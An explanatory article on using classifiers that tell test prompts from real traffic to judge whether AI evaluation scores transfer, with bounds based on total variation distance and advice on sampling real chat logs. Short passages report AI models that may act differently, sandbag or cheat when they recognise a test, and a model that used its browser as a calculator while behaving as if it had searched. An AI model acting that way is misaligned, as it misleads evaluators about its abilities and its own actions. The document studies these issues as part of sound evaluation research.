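# Using a classifier that tells test prompts from real traffic to judge whether evaluation results will transfer

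## What a test score is meant to predict, and what the classifier check adds

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models on fixed collections of prompts or tasks, and use the scores to predict how well the models will work in real use. The prediction can be wrong when real users' prompts differ from the test prompts. One proposed way to detect this is to train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and to treat its success as a warning that the scores may not carry over. The check takes little work because it compares only prompts, so nobody has to grade a model's answers to real requests, which usually come without an answer key.

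The *test set* is the fixed collection of prompts used in the evaluation. *Traffic* means the prompts and conversations a model receives from its real users and the systems that call it, such as an email program that sends every incoming message to a model for sorting. The *score gap* is the difference between a model's average scores on the test set and on traffic. A result *transfers* when that gap, or the change in model rankings between the test set and traffic, is small enough for the decision at hand.

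Suppose a company wants a coding assistant and looks up scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two test sets built from issue reports on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. A typical report describes the failure, lists the steps that reproduce it and explains what the program should have done. But the company's own staff will type one line into a chat window, saying that something crashes and needs fixing.

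*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared SWE-bench problems with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. Of the developers' requests, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, or that plus a minor detail such as a link. Only 7% of the SWE-bench problems were that sparse. The researchers then shortened 381 SWE-bench problems to match the real requests, without changing the underlying tasks or their reference fixes, and ran seven models on both versions. Every model did worse on the sparse version, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, fell from 53.9% of tasks solved to 45.9%. If the company requires an assistant that solves 40% of tasks, it would accept this model on either score, so the result transfers. If it requires 50%, the result doesn't transfer, because the company would accept the model on the original score and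 reject it on the sparse one.

Those 6.4 points are only part of the gap between test scores and performance on real traffic. The tasks still came from SWE-bench and a language model reworded them, so the figure isolates the effect of how people phrase requests. Real traffic also includes other codebases, easier and harder tasks, and follow-up messages. The seven models did not include the strongest coding models of the time, which might handle terse requests better.

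### Three uses of a score

How closely a test set has to resemble traffic depends on what somebody wants the score for.

One use of a test score is to estimate how often something will happen, such as how many bugs in a hundred the assistant will fix or how many conversations in 100,000 will contain a lie. For this use, the whole test set has to resemble real traffic, because the mix of prompts affects the average. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made such estimates at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message, had a candidate model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their predicted rates differed from the later real rates by a factor of 1.75 on average when they used recent conversations, and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024.

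Ranking models is less demanding, because a buyer who has to pick one needs the right order but not the right scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, review the evidence from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which computer-vision researchers competed for years. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt it in 2019 using the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for library cataloguing, reports a similar result for models that assign subjects to books. Its rankings correlated at 0.88 and 0.78 with rankings on two natural collections, where 1 would mean an identical order.

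Models keep their order when the difference between test and use hurts them all about equally, but sometimes it hurts some more than others. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on tests of common sense with rankings on practical language tasks, and found that models typically moved six or seven places. In the coding example, MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second on sparse requests, passing Qwen3.7 Plus. It led by only half a point, but Qwen3.7 Plus costs about two and a half times as much per task, so a buyer who trusted the original order would have paid more for no measurable benefit.

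The remaining use is stress-testing, the search for rare or dangerous failures. A faithful copy of traffic is poorly suited to this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence a run without harmful answers provides. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model produces some harm on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts without a harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. If the two rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, a run of 458 prompts without a harmful answer cuts the odds of the higher rate tenfold. Williams and colleagues make the related point that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

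Evaluators fill stress tests with traps and hostile requests that ordinary users seldom send. Kaur lists a match between test inputs and real inputs among the conditions for predicting behaviour in use, so a stress test built this way cannot support that prediction. It can still show that a model is capable of a given failure, and one reproduced case is enough to show this, however rare the prompt. A classifier will easily tell such a test set from real traffic, because evaluators designed it to be different.

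### The check and its two numbers

The check has three steps: label every prompt by its source, train a classifier on some of the prompts, and measure how well it sorts the ones held out of training. *Separability* is the name for how well it does. Suppose the held-out prompts comprise 100 from the test set and 900 from traffic, and the classifier sorts them like this:

| True source | Classifier answers "test" | Classifier answers "traffic" | Total |
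|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Traffic | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The classifier in the table gets 890 of the 1,000 prompts right, an accuracy of 89%. A useless classifier that answered "traffic" every time would get 90%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each of the two classes. The classifier in the table is right on 80% of test prompts and 90% of traffic prompts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.85. The useless one is right on none of the test prompts and all of the traffic, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance.

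Most classifiers give each prompt a score and then apply a cut-off. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the scores without a cut-off. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly drawn test prompt above a randomly drawn traffic prompt, and 0.5 is again chance. The prompts in the example form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. If the test prompt has the higher score in 82,800 of them, the AUROC is 0.92. This figure can't be calculated from the table alone, because the table shows only which side of the cut-off each prompt fell on. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses AUROC to compare real computer logs with synthetic ones.

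Either number can be high for trivial reasons. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for judging simulated users of search engines, warns that a classifier can separate real from simulated sessions by their timestamp format or by which fields are missing. The toolkit discards the classifier's result unless control runs, including one that uses only the metadata, score near chance.

### What a comparison of prompts can miss

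A score can change between test and use because the mix of prompts changes, or because the same prompt leads to a different outcome. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) illustrates this with a model that predicts who has a job. The model was trained on people in West Virginia and was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people the model often gets wrong, which is a change in the mix. Or people with identical characteristics may have different chances of having a job in the two states, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data won't fix the predictions.

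Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the split as a sum. In terms of scores, let $s_{\text{test}}(x)$ be the average score on prompt $x$ under test conditions and $s_{\text{use}}(x)$ the average score on the same prompt in real use. Then

$$\text{score gap} = \underbrace{E_{\text{test set}}[s_{\text{test}}] - E_{\text{traffic}}[s_{\text{test}}]}_{\text{change in the mix}} + \underbrace{E_{\text{traffic}}[s_{\text{test}} - s_{\text{use}}]}_{\text{change given the same prompt}}$$

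where $E$ stands for the average over the prompts named beneath it. Some invented numbers make it concrete. Let an assistant solve 60% of detailed requests and 50% of sparse ones under test conditions. A test set with nine detailed requests to every sparse one gives a score of 59%. Traffic with the opposite proportions would give 51%, so the mix accounts for 8 points. If slow tools and missing files in real use cost another 3 points on every kind of request, the true score is 48% and the gap is 11. Averages can also conceal a good deal. Singh and colleagues describe a model for predicting hospital readmissions whose accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another, a difference that could be harmless overall and still hide a serious decline for one group of patients.

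A classifier that sees only the prompts can detect only a change in the mix of prompts. In the invented case, it cannot detect the 3 points lost to slow tools. Such losses can be large in practice. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between their simulated environment and the real product. The conversations were real, so comparing prompts would probably have given little warning.

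*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. It matters here because a model may pick up the same cues as the classifier. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, underperform on purpose, or cheat.

### Where the idea comes from

Standard tests of whether two samples come from the same source work well when each observation is a single measurement, but they lose power when each observation has many. In 2003, the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed training a classifier on the pooled samples and comparing the scores it gives to each sample. His paper, *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*, was published in January 2004. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) used the classifier's held-out accuracy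 as the test statistic, including to judge whether computer-generated images pass for real ones. Many alternatives exist. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 methods in ten classes, one of which is classification.

Since 2025, researchers have applied classifiers to tests of AI models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on several tests for deception. The probe classed every prompt in an insider-trading test as test-like, but only 37% of those in AI Liar, a set whose entries are short and closer to real situations. Li and colleagues asked 12 language models to sort whole transcripts, including replies, into evaluation and real use, and the models reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. In the OpenAI study,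 a language model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of conventional test and 5.38% of real conversations, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.97.

Numbers like these are not alarming in themselves, because separability is common. Friedman warned that, given enough data, such tests nearly always find a difference, since two sources are seldom exactly alike. Some of the differences are also harmless. When Kim and colleagues rewrote formal bug reports in a casual tone and kept all the information, the average change in bugs fixed was zero, even though tone is one of the clearest differences between SWE-bench problems and chat messages. When they removed the statement of what the program should do, the models' solve rate fell by 8 points. A classifier could reach the same accuracy using either cue. An evaluator whose classifier can tell a test set from traffic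 therefore still needs to know how large a score gap that allows, how large a gap is likely, and when to stop relying on the score.

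## What the classifier's accuracy implies about the score gap

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. The TV between the test set and traffic determines how accurate the best possible classifier can be and limits how far a model's average score can differ between the two.

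Suppose a coding assistant receives only two types of request, detailed bug reports (type A) and one-line complaints (type B). The test set is 90% A and 10% B, while traffic is 20% A and 80% B. Within each type, the test requests and the real ones are alike. The probability that a request is type A differs by 0.7 between the test set and traffic, and no other event's probability differs by more, so TV is 0.7.

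### The best possible accuracy

Any classifier splits the possible prompts into a region $R$, where it answers "test", and the remainder, where it answers "traffic". Let $P(R)$ be the share of test prompts that fall in $R$ and $Q(R)$ the share of traffic that does. The classifier is right on $P(R)$ of the test prompts and on $1 - Q(R)$ of the traffic, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(R) + 1 - Q(R)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(R) - Q(R)\big].$$

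Only the difference $P(R) - Q(R)$ depends on the classifier, and its largest possible value is TV, by definition. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore $(1 + \text{TV})/2$. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this to compare road tests of self-driving cars. In the example, the best classifier labels every detailed report "test". It is right on 90% of test prompts and 80% of traffic, so its balanced accuracy is 0.85, which is $(1 + 0.7)/2$.

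$P$ has to be the distribution the test prompts were drawn from, not the list itself. Real users almost never type one of 500 test prompts word for word, so the TV distance between the list and any real traffic is close to 1. Measuring accuracy on held-out prompts avoids this problem, because a classifier that had only memorised the list would fail on them.

### The largest possible gap

Now let $s(x)$ be a model's average score on prompt $x$, between 0 and 1, and assume that it is the same under test conditions and in real use. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the shares of prompt $x$ in the test set and in traffic, then

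$$\text{score gap} = \sum_x s(x)\,\big[p(x) - q(x)\big].$$

Some prompts are more common in the test set and others are more common in traffic. Since both sets of shares add up to 1, the total excess on one side equals the total shortfall on the other, and each equals TV. The gap is widest when the model gets its highest score on every prompt with an excess and its lowest on every prompt with a shortfall. So

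$$|\text{score gap}| \le (s_{\max} - s_{\min}) \times \text{TV} \le \text{TV}.$$

When prompts fall into types, $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ can be the highest and lowest average scores among the types, and TV can be the distance between the mix of types in the test set and the mix in traffic. This works only if each type has the same average score in both.

The table below shows four models with different scores on the two types of prompt. Every row uses the same prompts, so TV is 0.7 and the best balanced accuracy is 0.85 throughout.

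| Score on A | Score on B | Test set score | Traffic score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 87% | 66% | 21 points |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 90% | 63% | 84% | −21 points |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

The scores of the model in the top row differ by 30 points between the two types, so its gap is 0.7 × 30 = 21 points. The second model does equally well on both types, so the mix doesn't affect its score. The third model will do better than its test score suggests. The gap reaches the full 70 points only for a model that always succeeds on one type and always fails on the other.

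Model rankings can change too. The model that scores 90% on type A and 60% on type B leads the one that scores 80% on both by 7 points on the test set, but trails it by 14 in traffic. The same inequality applies if $s(x)$ is the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt. That difference is +10 points on type A and −20 on type B, a range of 30, and 0.7 times 30 is again 21, the amount by which the lead changed. In the worst case, the difference can range from −1 to +1, so a lead is certain to survive only if it exceeds twice the TV.

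A small TV therefore rules out a large score gap caused by the mix of prompts. If TV is truly 0.02, the mix can shift an average score by at most 2 points. This holds for every model and every way of scoring between 0 and 1, so an evaluator needn't know which prompts the model finds hard. If TV is large, such as 0.7, the gap could be large or there could be none.

The SWE-bench comparison by Kim and colleagues is a real example of a large TV with a modest effect. Sparse requests made up 7% of one set and 88% of the other, so TV is at least 0.81 and the best balanced accuracy is at least 0.905. The inequality would then allow even the best of their seven models to fall to zero, but the sparse wording lowered scores by only 6.4 points on average.

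### A trained classifier only sets a floor

The best possible classifier is an abstraction, and an evaluator has only the one they trained. Its region $R$ is one of the many over which TV takes the maximum. If its true balanced accuracy is $b$, then

$$2b - 1 \le \text{TV}.$$

So the trained classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, but the guarantee about scores needs an upper bound. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0, which is compatible with any TV and hence with any score gap. The check's main weakness as reassurance is that a classifier's failure doesn't show that the test set resembles traffic, since a better classifier might have separated the two easily.

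In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) show that a classifier can miss a real difference between two distributions. They fitted a simple bell-shaped distribution to data with a visibly different shape and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. With too few samples or a poorly chosen neural network, the classifier's accuracy was 0.5, as if the distributions were identical.

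Even when the classifier works, the score gap can be about as large as the floor the classifier's accuracy sets on TV. In a synthetic case that Lu and colleagues built, the classifier was right 53.1% of the time, which gives a floor of 0.062. The score was the share of points above 1.5, and it was 34.7% in one sample and 41.0% in the other, a gap of 6.3 points. Multiplying the floor by a plausible range of scores, as if the floor were TV itself, would have predicted too small a gap.

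Sampling error further reduces the lower bound on TV. Suppose the classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on 1,000 held-out prompts, half from each source. A standard inequality that Lu and colleagues apply then puts its true accuracy at 0.81 or higher with 95% confidence, which reduces the lower bound on TV from 0.70 to 0.62.

Lu and colleagues also report figures from real road tests in which the driving software stayed the same. A classifier that compared scenes recorded in the same region in different weeks was right 53.3% of the time, which gives a floor of 0.067. For scenes from different regions in the same week, it was right 66.5% of the time, which gives a floor of 0.33. The higher accuracy is good evidence that regions differ more than weeks do, but we can't tell from the accuracy alone how much more often the car would drive uncomfortably in the other region.

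*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) gives estimators for the lowest possible balanced error rate, which is 1 minus the best balanced accuracy, and for the best possible AUROC. These would let an evaluator estimate the best possible accuracy instead of assuming that a trained classifier comes close to it, but they need "soft labels", meaning the probability that each item belongs to a given class. In some tasks, soft labels can come from averaging many annotators. A prompt has only a hard label, its known source, and nobody knows the probability that this exact text would come from the test set. The method allows for distorted soft labels as long as the distortion preserves their order, so a classifier's own outputs might work, but only if the classifier already ranks prompts almost correctly.

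Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that no finite sample allows an accurate estimate of TV between arbitrary distributions. An evaluator who wants to certify that two collections of free text are close therefore has to assume something about how they can differ.

### Reading an AUROC

Many studies report AUROC instead of balanced accuracy, but an AUROC narrows TV only to a range. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots, for each cut-off, the share of test prompts the classifier correctly flags against the share of traffic it wrongly flags. The curve's height above the diagonal is the difference between the two shares, $P(R) - Q(R)$, so it can't exceed TV.

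This limit on the height also limits the area. A curve that stays within TV of the diagonal leaves at least a triangle with two sides of length $1 - \text{TV}$ uncovered in the top left corner of the unit square, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})^2.$$

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) proves this inequality in an equivalent form and gives a pair of distributions that reaches the limit.

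The other direction depends on the curve's shape. Hajek and Kang (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, state that the best classifier's curve is concave, which means that it never sags below a straight line between two of its points. Somewhere it reaches a height of TV above the diagonal. Straight lines from there to the two ends of the curve enclose an area of $(1 + \text{TV})/2$, and the area under the curve is at least that large. Solving both inequalities for TV gives

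$$1 - \sqrt{2(1 - \text{AUROC})} \;\le\; \text{TV} \;\le\; 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1.$$

| AUROC of the best classifier | TV | Best balanced accuracy | Largest gap if scores range over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.11 to 0.20 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 3 to 6 points |
| 0.76 | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.65 to 0.76 | 9 to 16 points |
| 0.89 | 0.53 to 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.89 | 16 to 23 points |
| 0.99 | 0.86 to 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 26 to 29 points |

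Two invented cases, both with an AUROC of 0.89, show why the range is so wide. In the first, 53% of test prompts belong to types that never occur in traffic, 53% of traffic belongs to types missing from the test set, and the remaining prompts have the same distribution in both. The classifier can identify the source of any prompt of an unshared type but does no better than chance on the rest, and TV is 0.53. In the second, there are only two types of prompt, and one makes up 89% of the test set and 11% of traffic. Every prompt then carries some evidence of its source, but none is conclusive, and TV is 0.78.

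For a trained classifier, only the lower end of the range for TV holds, because a better classifier could have a higher AUROC. The best AUROC in Li and colleagues' study was 0.89. If that holds beyond their sample, the TV between their test transcripts and the real ones could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.

### Why rare behaviour escapes the check

A small TV limits the absolute difference between average scores in testing and in use, measured in percentage points. For a rare harm, the ratio between the predicted rate and the real one is usually what matters. Even if an evaluator somehow knew that TV was 0.01, so that no average could move by more than one percentage point, a harm seen in 1.7 of every 100,000 outputs in testing could still occur in about 1,000 of every 100,000 in use, nearly 600 times as often.

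A classifier would also struggle to detect a large change in a rare behaviour, even if it were given the model's outputs as well as the prompts. In one forecast by Williams and colleagues, the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the later rate was 35.2. If the outputs were alike in every other respect, TV would be 33.5 per 100,000, or 0.000335. The best possible balanced accuracy would then be 0.50017, less than 0.0002 above chance, although the behaviour had become about 21 times as common.

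The usual test for whether a classifier beats chance treats each of its answers as a coin toss and checks whether it was right more than half the time. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, detecting an accuracy of 0.50017 takes about 70 million held-out outputs. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites the general rule that the required number grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance, so halving the distance quadruples the sample needed.

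Counting the behaviour directly takes far fewer outputs. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 26,000 from each side, at the same significance level and chance of success. The evaluator would expect to find about nine cases on one side and probably none on the other. The accuracy test needs more outputs because it includes a guess about every ordinary one. Nearly all outputs are ordinary and carry no information about their source, so those guesses only add noise. Direct counting does require somebody to have thought of the behaviour and to be able to recognise it reliably.

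The ratio of a prompt's share of traffic to its share of the test set gives a more useful limit on rare failures than TV does. This ratio is the prompt's *importance weight*, which evaluators also use to reweight scores. In the two-type example, the highest weight is eight, for type B requests, so the failure rate in traffic can be at most eight times the failure rate on the test set. A model that passes 99% of the test must therefore pass at least 92% of real requests, whereas the limit based on TV alone guarantees only 29%. Likewise, a harm with a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 on the test set could reach at most 13.6 per 100,000 in traffic.

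*Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) develops limits of this more exact kind. For each average under one distribution, it traces which averages are possible under the other, rather than giving a single distance. These limits are difficult to apply to real prompts because traffic may contain a type of request that the test set lacks. The importance weight for that type is then infinite, so the ratio has no upper limit.

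### Counting only the differences a model could act on

TV counts every difference between two sets of prompts, including those that may not affect the score, such as punctuation habits. Ben-David and colleagues call it overly strict for this reason. They studied classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another, such as a spam filter moved to a new user's mailbox. A model from a limited class can make only certain patterns of mistakes, so they proposed counting only differences that could affect those patterns.

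Let $H$ be a class of models that answer yes or no, such as all linear classifiers that work from word counts. The *H-divergence* is twice the largest difference, between the two sources, in how often any one member of $H$ answers yes. To measure it, a researcher trains members of $H$ to separate the sources. If the best of them has a balanced accuracy of $b$, half the H-divergence is $2b - 1$. This is the earlier formula for TV with the best classifier in the class in place of the best classifier of any kind. (The doubling is a convention, and some authors double TV as well, so a published figure may need halving.)

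A yes is not the same as an error, however. To get from answers to errors, Ben-David and colleagues suppose that some member of $H$, written $h^*$, does well on both sources. If $h^*$ is nearly always right, another model $h$ is wrong mostly where it disagrees with $h^*$. So the relevant difference is how much more often two members of $H$ can disagree on one source than on the other. The *HΔH-divergence*, written $d_{H\Delta H}$, is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in the class. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the result is

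$$\text{error}_{\text{traffic}}(h) \le \text{error}_{\text{test}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the error rate of $h^*$ on the test set plus its error rate on traffic. A large $\lambda$ means that no single model in the class suits both sources, and then the inequality promises very little.

The researchers tested the idea on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchen goods and electronics, which a model had to sort into positive and negative. They trained linear classifiers to tell the product categories apart, then compared how well these worked with how well a sentiment model trained on one category worked on another. The more distant a category was from clothing by this measure, the more errors a sentiment model trained on it made on clothing reviews. But the distance didn't predict the size of the errors. For books and DVDs, the distance alone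 was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, so it was not useful as a numerical limit.

That experiment also gave a lower bound where the inequality needs an upper bound on the HΔH-divergence. A trained linear classifier gives a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is itself no larger than the HΔH-divergence. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, so more effort would not reliably fix this. Estimating $\lambda$ also requires correct answers for the traffic. Ben-David and colleagues treated it as negligible for sentiment, where the same words tend to be positive or negative whatever the product. They acknowledge that somebody with enough labelled data to measure $\lambda$ would have little need to adapt a model from elsewhere. Likewise, an evaluator with that data could grade the model on the labelled requests and skip the classifier.

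Linear classifiers over word counts can react to only a few kinds of difference, but a large language model can respond to almost any feature of a text. A class $H$ wide enough to include everything such a model might do would probably give a divergence not much smaller than TV.

Restricting the score is more promising than restricting the model. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) defines an *integral probability metric* as the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, across all functions in a chosen class. If the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the metric is TV. If it contains only the function that gives one model's score on each prompt, the metric is the size of that model's score gap. An evaluator can choose a class in between, such as all functions that depend on how complete a request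 is but not on its tone. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) shows that several such metrics correspond to the best performance of a classifier restricted to the same class of functions, so the classifier check can measure them too.

This restriction also solves the floor problem. If the score depends on a prompt only through its type, and there are ten types, an evaluator can count how often each occurs in a few thousand prompts and compute the distance between the two mixes almost exactly. That figure is a ceiling as well as a floor if the list of types captures every difference that affects the score. For the bug reports that Kim and colleagues rewrote, a list based on tone would have missed the difference that mattered, which was whether the report stated what the program should do. The computed limit would then have been wrong, and the evaluator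 would have had no sign of the error.

### When the same prompt leads to a different score

Every limit so far covers only the change in the mix of prompts. If $s_{\text{test}}(x)$ and $s_{\text{use}}(x)$ also differ, the inequality needs another term:

$$|\text{score gap}| \le (s_{\max} - s_{\min}) \times \text{TV} + E_{\text{traffic}}\big|s_{\text{test}} - s_{\text{use}}\big|,$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ refer to scores under test conditions. Ben-David and colleagues include a term of this kind in their simplest bound, for the case where the correct answer to the same input differs between the two sources. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls it posterior drift. Even if the prompts are identical and TV is 0, this term can be anything from 0 to 1.

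This can happen with an AI assistant in several ordinary ways. The tools may differ, so a request to fix a failing program runs on a clean copy of the code in the test but on a half-configured laptop in real use. A product with memory may add notes from earlier sessions, so "do it the same way as last time" means something different for each user. The grading may also differ, because an automatic test suite accepts any fix that passes, while a developer may reject one that is hard to read. Finally, a model that misreads a vague request fails a test that allows only one reply, but in a conversation the user can correct it. That last difference would make the test score too low, so the extra term can favour the model.

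An evaluator can help the classifier detect some of these differences by giving it everything the model receives, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), stored notes, tool results and earlier messages. If the test environment returns tidier tool results than the real one, a classifier that reads them can detect this, and the difference counts towards TV. The evaluator then has to assume that the same full input leads to the same average score, which is easier to defend. The classifier still can't detect differences in grading or in what the user does next, because both happen after the model has replied.

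How much the environment's faithfulness matters varies by case. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts by Williams and colleagues, a perfectly faithful environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

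## Choosing the sample of real traffic

Every limit on the score gap depends on the distance between the test set and traffic, but an evaluator can measure only the distance to whatever sample of traffic they have. If the sample comes from different users or an earlier year, the classifier's accuracy describes the wrong comparison. Total variation distance (TV) obeys the triangle inequality, which limits the error:

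$$\big|\text{TV}(\text{test set}, \text{traffic}) - \text{TV}(\text{test set}, \text{source})\big| \le \text{TV}(\text{source}, \text{traffic}),$$

where the source is the population behind the sample. A source that lies 0.3 from the real traffic can make a test set look up to 0.3 too far away or 0.3 too close.

Suppose 10% of the requests to a company's assistant concern programming and the rest are everyday questions. An evaluator builds a test set with this mix but can't get the company's logs, so they compare the test set with a public collection in which 40% of requests concern programming. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is 0.3, so the best classifier reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.65, although nothing is wrong with the test set.

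The opposite mistake, using a sample that resembles the test set but not current traffic, is worse because it hides a real difference. Suppose the test set is 40% programming because somebody drew it from the logs of an older version, which mostly programmers used, while current traffic is only 10% programming. A classifier that compares the test set with those old logs would do no better than chance, which would wrongly suggest that the results will transfer. A model that gets 90% of programming requests right and 70% of everyday ones would score 78% on this test but 72% on current traffic.

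### From the product to the privacy filter

The first things to consider are the product and its users, because people ask different chatbots for different things. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, sorted messages to five chatbots by topic. Seeking information made up 63.3% of requests to Perplexity, which is built around web search, and 34.2% of requests to ChatGPT. That difference alone means the total variation distance between their traffic is at least 0.29. Traffic can differ as much between two ways of reaching the same company's models. The trade publication TechInformed reports that in November 2025 Anthropic classed 45% of conversations on its chat site as automation, which roughly means the user hands the task over. The figure was 75% among customers who call its models from their own software.

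A product that hasn't launched has no traffic, so its evaluator has to use traffic from a pilot or from the most similar existing product. The result then depends partly on a guess about who will use the new product.

The period the sample comes from matters because use changes quickly. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of all use to more than 70%. The total variation distance between a sample from before that growth and traffic after it would be at least 0.17. The safest choice is the most recent few weeks, starting after the last big change to the model or the interface.

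Next, the evaluator has to decide what counts as one item. A message such as "shorter, please" makes sense only with the conversation before it, so the natural item is the new message together with everything that precedes it. Many test sets contain only opening messages, and a classifier will separate those from full conversations by length. In that case the check is worth running twice, first on opening messages alone to compare topics and wording, then on full inputs to see how much follow-up messages add to the difference.

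Sampling by message gives heavy users more weight than sampling by user does. If 95 light users send two messages a week and five heavy users send 100 each, the heavy users are 5% of the people but send 72% of the messages. Sampling by conversation gives a different mix again. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* notes that some reported shares changed when the company began sampling messages uniformly, instead of picking conversations and then one message from each. The sampling unit should match what the score measures. Estimating how many replies contain an error requires a sample of messages, while estimating how many users encounter an error requires a sample of users.

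Privacy filters then remove part of what the evaluator chose. In the same document, OpenAI says its usage statistics exclude users who opted out of sharing messages for training, users who give an age under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. Banned accounts probably sent more than their share of harmful requests, so a safety test would look less like this sample than like the full traffic. Filters can also alter the text they keep. If a filter replaces every name in traffic with a placeholder and the test prompts keep their names, a classifier can tell the two apart by the placeholder. Running the same filter over the test prompts prevents this.

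### Where a sample can come from

A provider's own recent logs are the best source, but few outsiders can get them. The main alternatives are public collections of chats, and the users in each were recruited differently.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. They hosted the chatbot on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so its visitors were probably more technical than most. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes this but still considers WildChat probably the best public collection. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the latest release of WildChat has nearly 4.7 million conversations, and almost 95% of its users appear only once.

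LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from two websites, the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, where visitors tried out 25 models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Because the visitors were testing models, a test set could resemble their messages more than it resembles ordinary use, which complicates the classifier check.

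Yan and colleagues built ShareChat from conversations that users had published through share links, which the researchers found through the Internet Archive. Users choose which conversations to publish and presumably leave out the dull and embarrassing ones. ShareChat conversations average 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in WildChat. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat.

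The three collections differ so much that no test set could match them all. Yan and colleagues found that the average user message is about 70 tokens (word fragments) long in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 135 in ShareChat and nearly 2,000 in WildChat. *WildVis* (2024) shows that WildChat has a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has a cluster about chemistry.

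These collections are poor substitutes for coding sessions, where a request comes with files, tool results and a whole codebase. Anyone evaluating coding agents needs logs of such sessions, such as the developers' requests that Kim and colleagues compared with SWE-bench, or the dedicated collection SWE-chat.

Providers also publish summaries of use. These contain no prompts, so a classifier can't train on them, but an evaluator can check a sample's mix of topics against them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives monthly shares by topic for individual ChatGPT accounts. It leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks of requests to the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and Gemini's developer API.

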